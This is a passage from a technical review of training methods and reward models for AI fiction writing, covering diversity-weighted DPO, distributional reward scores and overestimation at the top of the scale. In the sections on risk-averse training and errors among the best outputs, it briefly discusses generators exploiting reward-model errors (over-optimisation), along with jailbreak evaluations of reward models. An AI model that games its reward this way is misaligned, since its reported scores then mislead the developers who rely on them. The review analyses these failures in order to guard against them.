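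Accuracy was much lower with new readers and new stories. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories each for 40 prompts, then used their reward model to find the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They showed these pairs to 46 crowd workers, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. Readers chose the higher-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the other story 41 percent of the time. This is a weak result, given that each pair came from the two extremes of a large group.

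Reader disagreement explains part of the gap. If lay readers agree with one another as rarely as they did in the studies that Spangher and colleagues collected, even a model that always picked the majority's favorite would match individual readers at most 64 to 75 percent of the time. The pooled 57 percent could also mean either that readers split almost evenly on every pair, which would suggest that the stories were divisive, or that they largely agreed on each pair and often rejected the reward model's choice.

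### Learning more from unusual winners

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used votes to train generators directly. They started from DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a winning story w and a losing story l, DPO minimizes

loss = −ln σ( λ · ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − λ · ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), π is the generator, π₀ is the starting model and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The loss falls when the generator makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.

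Diversified DPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how much the winner differs from the other stories for the same prompt. An embedding model turns each story into a list of numbers, and the winner's deviation is its average distance from the rest. A rescaling then sets the smallest weight to zero and the average weight to one. If four stories have deviations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29.

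The weight doesn't change which story wins, so an unusual story with few votes gets no credit for being unusual, the way it might with a diversity bonus. But the most typical story for each prompt gets a weight of zero even if readers loved it. With at most four stories per prompt, this lowered the quality of the model's writing, and Chung and colleagues fixed the problem by setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or by choosing better winners. When a prompt has only two stories, both get a weight of 1 because they are equally far from each other, and the method becomes ordinary DPO. This applies to at least half of the 95,805 training prompts.

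To score stories automatically, Chung and colleagues trained a reward model to predict votes. Vote totals are extremely skewed, with a median of 2, a mean of 26 and a maximum of 23,079. They compressed the scale by taking logarithms 100 times, which made the gap between 1 and 6 votes larger than the gap between 6 and 23,079. They also minimized the absolute error, which is equivalent to the quantile loss at q = 0.5, so the reward model is trained to predict a median. Raising q to 0.8 would train it to predict an upper quantile of vote totals across similar stories, rather than of different readers' ratings of one story. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual votes.

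The best generator, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored almost as well as GPT-4o on this measure, and its stories for one prompt differed in content about as much as human-written ones. Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. Three people judged each comparison, and the majority decided.

| Question | Diversified DPO | GPT-4o | Diversified DPO | Ordinary DPO |
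|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% | 50% | 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% | 0% | 62% | 26% |

The quality lead over ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. The quality question is about the best of four stories, like max@k with k = 4, so a set with more uneven quality can win without having better stories on average. Taking the majority of three judgments also hides any story that only one evaluator loved. The evaluators read summaries instead of the full stories, so their answers reflect plot and ideas more than prose.

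In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained the same Llama model with diversified DPO on their own selection of data and got a very different result. Only 1.7 percent of its stories were complete, and 60 percent contained comments that were not part of the story. Three people read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and gave this model an average of 1.79 out of 5 for quality.

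Differences in data or training settings may explain some of this. The measures of quality also differ. A missing ending or a stray author's note may not show up in a summary, and neither would necessarily lower a story's score much under a reward model trained on Reddit votes. There is fairly good evidence that diversified DPO adds variety, but mixed evidence that it preserves quality.

### Creativity ratings with the disagreement removed

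*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) used data much closer to what a delight probability requires. Its dataset contains more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 tests of creativity, including poems, metaphors and unusual uses for objects. Between two and 75 people rated each response.

They then removed most of the information about disagreement in three steps. First, they used a statistical model to identify raters whose scores carried little information, and a search procedure to drop them. Next, they combined the remaining ratings of each response into one score from 10 to 50. Finally, they trained only on responses whose raters fully agreed about creativity. They say this follows good practice in psychology but "may also mask genuine sources of rater disagreement". Story B could not have passed the final step. The first step might have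 removed a reader with consistent but unusual taste, because that reader's scores are little help in predicting what everyone else likes.

Their training method extends diversified DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by a sum of up to four measurements of the winner:

weight = a · diversity + b · novelty + c · surprise + d · quality

The developer chooses a, b, c and d. Diversity is again the average distance from other responses. Novelty measures how far apart in meaning the words within a response are, compared with what is usual for that prompt. Surprise is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, and quality is the score from an ordinary reward model.

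Training with any of the first three measurements raised the corresponding property of the output, and adding the quality measurement partly reversed the gain. The effect on quality depends on how it is measured. Before any preference training, Ismayilzada and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human responses. Their own reward model ranked it last for quality, but the quality score of NoveltyBench, an independent test of varied output, ranked it first. A generator's apparent loss or gain in quality could likewise reverse under a different measure.

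The human evaluation consists of 320 comparisons on one sentence-completion task with four prompts. Participants picked the more creative of two responses, without knowing that a model had written them. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, including GPT-4o, and adding the quality measurement made it slightly less successful. With five trained versions and four baselines, there were only about 16 comparisons per pairing, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. The results suggest that people noticed the added creativity in single responses, but they don't show whether people disagreed about those responses.

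The trained models also produced unsafe or toxic text more often, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The dataset includes answers to tests of malevolent creativity, so the cause may be the data rather than the objective.

### Multiplying quality by variety

Diversified DPO learns from a fixed collection of stories. DARLING, a method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed, scores new outputs during training. A classifier decides which of a generator's eight responses to a prompt mean the same thing, and each response earns

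reward = quality score × share of the other responses that differ from it

Suppose six of eight stories share a plot and the other two are each unique. In DARLING, a story with the shared plot differs from two of the other seven, so a quality score of 8 is multiplied by 2/7 and becomes 2.3. A unique story with a quality score of 3 keeps all 3 points and ranks higher. This pressure toward weak but unusual stories eases as the shared plot becomes less common. Diversified DPO doesn't have this problem.

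Multiplying quality by diversity also requires a quality score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons between responses don't supply. If a unique story has a quality of 1.5 and a diversity of 1, and another story has a quality of 2 and a diversity of 0.5, the products are 1.5 and 1, so the unique story ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both quality scores leaves every comparison between the stories unchanged, but the products become −1.5 and −0.5, so the unique story ranks lower.

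Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 general chat prompts, using a reward model to give each response a single quality score. They tested the trained models on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, where GPT-4o judges the responses, and counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
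|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality + variety | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × variety, dividing by the standard deviation | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × rare phrases | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING (quality × variety, no division) | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding variety improves quality as well. On this test, however, most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO seems to come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies small and unreliable differences between scores. Without that step, GRPO reaches a win rate of 68.1 percent with no reward for variety. The win rates have margins of error of about three or four points, so the last five rows are effectively tied.

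The effect on variety is much clearer. With the smaller model, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING raised it slightly above the untrained model's level. The 70-billion-parameter model gave 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING. On EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DARLING scored 905 to GRPO's 659 with the smaller model and 1531 to 1261 with the larger one. DARLING's outputs did especially well on originality and avoiding cliché. These comparisons used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, so they can't separate the two causes.

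Once Li and colleagues had put the two scores on the same scale, adding the variety score worked about as well as multiplying by it. The choice of variety measure mattered more. Rewarding phrases that appeared in no other response gave a high win rate but far fewer distinct answers. In mathematics training, the same reward led the model to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was.

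The experiment convincingly measured whether a model can produce varied answers that one AI judge still rates highly. No people judged the outputs, so the results don't show whether human readers would love any of the stories.

### Paying for variety above a threshold

A developer can also withhold the reward for variety until an output is good enough. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos do this for short stories with their method, DivLM. They first train a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then add back 60 percent of the parameter change from its original instruction tuning. Adding back all of it made the model reliable but repetitive, while adding back too little left the model unable to keep meeting the quality threshold.

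Training then uses GRPO with ten stories per prompt. A story's quality score is the share of three checks it passes: it must follow the prompt, be complete and contain no outside comments. Seriously flawed text gets −1. A story that passes at least two checks also earns a variety score between 0 and 1, which is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over nine genres, three styles and three tones and use different names. A language model assigns the categories, and it agreed with human labels about 90 percent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

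Training raised the Llama model's average quality measure from 0.92 to 0.99 and its average variety score from 0.38 to 0.71. The average number of genres among ten stories rose from about two to between three and four. In the human evaluation, DivLM scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. DQO, an earlier method that rewards groups of outputs for lying far apart in an embedding space, scored 4.01 and 2.82. This is good evidence that people notice the extra variety and don't find the stories worse.

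The results also depended on the definition of variety. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the categories with distance in an embedding space, that distance rose slightly more, but variety of tone and style fell below its level before reinforcement learning.

However, the training score doesn't distinguish a competent story from a superb one. Both pass all three checks, so only their genres, styles, tones and names affect what the generator learns. Stories A and B would get the same quality score if both were complete and followed the prompt. A story that fails one check but has a variety score of 0.8 scores higher than a story that passes all three with a variety score of 0.4, by 1.47 to 1.40. Human evaluators made finer distinctions between the final stories, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos averaged the ratings across evaluators and prompts.

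*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a related method, MoDA, that adds six numbered roles. The system prompt tells the model which role it is, and each role answers the same user's prompt. A response above the quality threshold earns a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five. If five roles write the same story and one writes something different, only the different one earns much of this reward. The threshold depends on how well the untrained model answers the same prompt. MoDA also rewards quality directly, but unlike a risk-seeking score, which rises faster as quality improves, this reward levels off above the threshold.

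The roles are just numbers, with no personalities or instructions. Six handwritten personas produced less variety than the numbers did, and the numbers helped much less without the training. When a user wants only one answer, the developer can leave out the number to get the model's ordinary behavior.

The paper reports improvements in both variety and quality, but for one of its two creative-writing tests it measures quality by accuracy on general benchmarks such as school mathematics and factual questions. NoveltyBench scores the responses themselves, although only some of its prompts are creative. The table shows the average distance between responses, then quality.

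| Generator | Untrained | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 0.22 / 4.58 | 0.38 / 4.87 | 0.47 / 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 0.26 / 4.90 | 0.33 / 5.06 | 0.80 / 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 / 4.80 | not tested | 0.39 / 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.41 / 4.14 | not tested | 0.52 / 2.70 |

DivPO is a form of DPO that prefers unusual good responses to common bad ones. MoDA increased variety for all four generators, but quality rose for two and fell sharply for the other two, one of which had the largest gain in variety. The paper also reports results for DARLING retrained on Qwen3-8B. With the original training prompts, distance between responses rose to 0.34 while quality fell to 4.00. With a different mixture of prompts, distance rose only to 0.28, but quality rose to 5.24. A method's effect on quality can evidently depend on the generator and the training prompts.

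MoDA's numbered roles learn to differ from one another, but the same reward model scores them all, so no role is trained to suit a particular group of readers. In principle, one role could serve readers who like ghost stories and another readers who like comedy.

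## Evidence from risk-averse training and errors at the top of the scale

Developers have mostly used predicted rating distributions to avoid outputs that some people would rate very badly, not to find works that some people would love. The formulas for the two uses are nearly the same with the sign reversed, but different mistakes matter. A risk-averse developer who misjudges a work usually just loses a good one, while a developer who searches for the highest upper tail tends to select works whose upper tail the reward model has overestimated.

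### Training away from the worst ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their two distributional heads on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test case paired a safe answer with a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They trained the heads on the unmarked mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so an answer that is helpful but harmful should get a wide predicted spread. To penalize that spread, they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

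| Reward model (trained on the mixed labels) | Score | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance head | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance head | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical head | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical head | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional heads did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their means, so the whole improvement comes from using the low percentile. This is the clearest evidence that a predicted spread can be useful. But the disagreement came from two labeling instructions, and a harmful request is easy to recognize from its text. Differences in literary taste are probably much harder to predict. The test also ranked existing answers rather than training a generator.

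Dorka did train generators. Both were Llama 3 chat models with 8 billion parameters, trained with two outputs per prompt. One learned from the mean of the quantile model's predicted distribution. The other learned from the average of

−exp(−λr)

where r is a predicted rating and λ is a positive number. This ranks works in the same order as the exponential-utility score with a negative β. The risk-averse generator finished with higher predicted 5th to 25th percentiles than the other, and with about the same predicted mean. Dorka concludes that it produces fewer very poor responses.

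That conclusion is weak because the same quantile model both trained and graded the generators. A generator that had learned to exploit the model's errors could have shown the same improvement. Each kind of training was also run only once, so chance could account for some of the gap.

Wang and colleagues used the spread from their diffusion reward model to choose among finished responses. They compared choosing by the mean with choosing by a lower confidence bound:

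mean − 0.4 · standard deviation

The lower bound did better in all nine settings, but by very little. The smallest gain was from 51.21 to 51.27 percent and the largest from 68.23 to 68.61. On related tests, changing only the random seed produces a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The nine settings aren't independent, since several use the same prompts with different numbers of candidates. When Wang and colleagues trained a chat model, they used the mean and ignored the spread.

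### Reversing the sign

Each of these rules has a risk-seeking counterpart. The table shows the results of applying both versions to the ratings of stories A and B, using β = −1 and β = 1 to illustrate Dorka's rule.

| Rule | Risk-averse score, A / B | Reversed score, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, reversed to the 99th | 6 / 3 | 7 / 10 |
| Exponential utility, β = −1, reversed to 1 | 6.38 / 3.69 | 6.62 / 8.83 |
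| Mean − 0.4 SD, reversed to mean + 0.4 SD | 6.3 / 4.7 | 6.7 / 7.1 |

All three risk-averse rules rank A above B, and reversing each rule reverses the ranking. Dorka's example of what risk-averse training should discourage is a response that some users find excellent and others find poor, but a developer of fiction-writing AI might want to encourage such responses.

Reversing the sign on a reward model trained for chat could have a very different effect. With the jailbreak data, scoring answers by the 99th percentile would tend to favor those that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The effect of using an upper quantile depends on why the labels disagree, so a developer would need ratings from readers of fiction.

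Non-exhaustive literature searches through December 2026 found no experiment that reversed the sign on a predicted reader-rating distribution. The nearest examples work on the output-score distribution instead. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, introduce Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a developer choose any quantile of the scores and specify how much to improve it. The method adds terms to the reward to enforce these targets, and can handle several kinds of score at once. They report that it improved results at the targeted tails in conversation and programming while maintaining overall performance.

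The method could target an upper quantile as well as a lower one. If the 80th percentile of a generator's story scores must reach 9, then about a fifth of its stories must score 9 or more. A developer could enforce that by giving a bonus to every story that reaches 9 and raising the bonus until enough stories do. But if each story's score is a mean rating, the bonus favors stories that readers agree are excellent.

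*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes maximizing the average of the highest output scores to seek novelty, and the average of the lowest to avoid failures. It also warns that favoring the highest scores can reduce average performance.

Other recent work is purely risk-averse. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average, and reports less harmful chat responses with competitive helpfulness. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) steers an image generator away from its worst results without retraining it. It reports better tails with competitive averages in tests that include a score for aesthetic quality.

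The formula that Liang and Yu use for the worst outcomes also shows what happens at the top. Applied to high scores instead of high costs, it gives

upper-tail mean = t + (1/p) · E[max(0, score − t)]

where p is the share of outputs in the tail and t is the score that marks its lower edge. With p = 0.2, every point above t counts five times, including any point that the reward model awarded by mistake.

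### Why the highest estimates are too high

Suppose a generator writes 100 stories, each of which would delight exactly 20 percent of readers. Five readers rate each story, and the developer keeps the one that delighted the largest share. The chance that at least four of a story's five readers are delighted is

5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067

The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 stories is

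1 − (1 − 0.0067)^100 ≈ 0.49

So about half the time, the developer will find a story that appears to delight at least 80 percent of readers. At least one story will almost certainly appear to delight 60 percent or more. Using more readers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 25 readers per story, there is still an 83 percent chance that the highest-scoring story appears to delight at least 40 percent, twice the true share.

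A reward model's errors come from prediction rather than from sampling five readers, but selecting for high scores affects them in the same way. Training also generates far more than 100 stories. Among 10,000 stories like these, about three would delight all five of their readers by chance.

Choosing the highest *mean* also favors overestimates, but upper quantiles are usually harder to estimate. Suppose 100 stories are equally good and the errors in their predicted means are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction will be about 1.25 points too high on average. If the errors in the predicted 80th percentile have twice the variance, as they would if both were estimated from the same number of normally distributed ratings, the highest prediction will be about 1.8 points too high on average.

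A developer can correct for part of this by pulling extreme estimates toward the average. Suppose the true delight probabilities of stories follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, with a mean of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The best estimate for a story that delighted four of its five readers is then 40 percent, rather than the observed 80 percent. A well-calibrated reward model makes a similar correction, but it does so reliably only for stories like those in its training data.

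### Errors among the best outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why errors at the top of the scale matter so much, even with an ordinary training score. Under a KL penalty, the best generator gives exponentially more weight to outputs with higher scores, so an error among the best outputs does far more damage than an equally large error among the worst.

In their theoretical model, the starting model's true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model assigns the same scores in the wrong order. The table uses their formula to show, for three reward models, the chance that an output of the trained generator is truly better than a random output of the starting model.

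| Reward model | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Reverses the order of the best tenth | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Reverses the order of everything below the best tenth | 64% | 97% | 99% |

With a weak penalty, a reward model that is accurate only on the best tenth of outputs is almost as good as a perfect one. In the second row, quality rises and then falls as λ shrinks. This is the usual pattern of over-optimization, in which the generator's score from the reward model keeps rising while its outputs get worse.

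This model assumes that outputs of equal quality get equal scores, but a real reward model might overrate one kind of story and underrate another that is just as good. If the overrated kind is rare in the starting model but scores very high, the damage could be much greater than in the table. The result still implies that the stories with the highest predictions matter most when training on a predicted 80th percentile. A developer is also likely to have the fewest human ratings for those stories.

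Zhang and colleagues address this by making the reward model distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Their reward model is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes the first version, and a smaller model checks which criteria a response meets. Stronger models then supply sample responses. GPT-4.1 compares the two that score highest under the current rubric and adds or refines criteria to capture the difference. Repeating this focuses the rubric on distinctions among the best responses.

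They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on each version of the rubric. The first three columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of a stronger model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of high-quality responses, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on high-quality pairs |
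|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer training runs on health and finance, generators trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined once peaked early and then declined. Those trained on the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics began to decline much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so that differences between judges wouldn't confuse the comparison. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on a separate health benchmark with criteria from experts, so the gain isn't just agreement with GPT-4.1.

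The remedy would need changes for fiction, because readers may disagree about which of two excellent stories is better. Turning the difference between the stories into a rubric criterion would build one judge's taste into the rubric and penalize the story other readers prefer. A developer could ask several readers which story they prefer and add a criterion only when nearly all of them agree. When readers are divided, the reward model should learn to predict the share who prefer each story.

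### Separating disagreement from ignorance

The natural reply to the overestimation problem is to reward spread that comes from reader disagreement and penalize spread that comes from model uncertainty. With an ensemble of distributional reward models, the total variance of the predicted ratings divides into two parts:

total variance = average of the variances that the models predict + variance of their predicted means

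The first part is meant to represent disagreement among readers, and the second is meant to represent uncertainty in the models' estimates. The same idea works for a delight probability. Suppose five reward models predict 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 for one story, and 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70 for another. The averages are 0.30 and 0.35, so a developer comparing only averages would choose the second story. Subtracting one standard deviation of the five predictions gives about 0.29 and 0.06, so the first story then scores much higher.

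*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence for penalizing the reward model's variance. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty lowered the estimated risk by a statistically significant amount for each tested pair of language model and reward model. The benefit shrank when the variance differed less from output to output, as one would expect, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order.

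The weight of a penalty or bonus also needs to be chosen carefully. *RVPO* (2026) penalizes the variance among several scores for one output, such as separate scores for accuracy and structure. In training on medical questions, benchmark results rose and fell irregularly as the penalty's weight increased, though each weight was tested in only one run. According to the paper, the penalty grows without limit as the scores diverge. A bonus based on variance would also grow without limit, and could outweigh every other part of the training score.

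The harder problem is that current reward models probably don't separate the two kinds of spread. Siththaranjan et al. and Dorka both say their methods model differences among people, not the reward model's uncertainty. But with one rating per work, a model that can't tell good stories from poor ones also predicts a wide spread. If every model in an ensemble has this weakness, they all predict the same wide spread, and the formula above counts it as reader disagreement.

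Wang and colleagues present the spread from their diffusion model as a picture of human disagreement, but they also use it to detect unreliable choices. For each prompt, they measured how often a randomly sampled rating for the second-best response exceeded one for the best, and discarded the 30 percent of choices where this happened most often. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 50.8 to 57.0 percent. Mathematics answers are right or wrong, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the gain.

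This doesn't prove that the width of the spread measures ignorance. The two responses' samples also overlap more when their means are close, so discarding close comparisons could improve accuracy even if every response had the same spread. The lower-confidence-bound test better isolates the effect of spread, because only differences in standard deviation can change which response it selects. Its gains on tasks with checkable answers were all below 0.2 points. Some of the spread may therefore reflect unreliability, but the tests don't show how much.

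A direct test would use stories that each have many ratings, including some stories in forms missing from the training data. If all readers give an unfamiliar story a 7, a good ensemble should report high model uncertainty and low reader disagreement. If readers split over a familiar kind of story, it should report the reverse. The literature searches found no such test.

### Fresh readers, separate judges and a floor on low ratings

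The most reliable safeguard is to show the selected works to new readers. If the developer in the 100-story example shows the apparent winner to 20 people who haven't rated it, on average four of them will be delighted. There is only about a 0.3 percent chance that half or more will be, so the developer will nearly always discover the error. This check brings the total to 520 ratings, compared with 2,500 for showing all 100 stories to 25 readers each. The developer has to judge the winner by the new ratings alone, because pooling them with the original five would typically give eight delighted readers out of 25, or 32 percent, which is still too high.

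During training, the same check means regularly collecting ratings of the generator's latest stories and updating the reward model with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy for over-optimization, but an expensive and slow one. It would be even slower for long fiction.

A formal guarantee can supplement these checks. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate an automatic scorer against human judgments so that a chosen measure of bad outcomes stays within a limit with high probability. The measure can be any weighted average of loss quantiles. Such guarantees normally require new outputs to resemble those used for calibration, so a developer would have to recalibrate as the generator changed.

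Judge models not used in training cost less than human readers. If a second reward model's errors are independent of the first's, selecting a story with the first will not inflate the second's score for it. Dorka's experiment would have been much more informative with such a judge. But two reward models built on the same backbone and ratings are likely to share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes ensembles whose members are drawn independently from one distribution, such as separate training runs. Averaging more runs reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. For fiction, a separate judge should therefore be trained on different readers' ratings and, if possible, use a different backbone.

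A floor on low ratings addresses another danger, which is that the generator may please some readers by upsetting others. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that adding up several scores can hide one that is critically low, and it sets a minimum acceptable level for each. It also gives less credit for improvements to scores that are already satisfactory. A developer who wants delighted readers would borrow only the minimum, and apply it to readers' ratings:

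score = delight probability − w · max(0, share of readers who rate the work 2 or lower − 0.1)

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, which begins once more than 10 percent of readers give a very low rating. Story B's unhappy readers all give 3, so it keeps its full score of 0.3. If those five readers gave 1 instead, half the ratings would be very low, and with w = 1 the score would fall to −0.1. A floor at 3 instead of 2 would penalize B with its current ratings, so the developer has to decide which low ratings reflect ordinary dislike and which are a reason to reject the story.

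Estimates of the low end are as noisy as those of the high end. A story that 20 percent of readers would rate 1 or 2 has a 33 percent chance of getting no such rating from five readers. Selection also favors these lucky stories, so the new readers need to check the floor as well as the delight probability.
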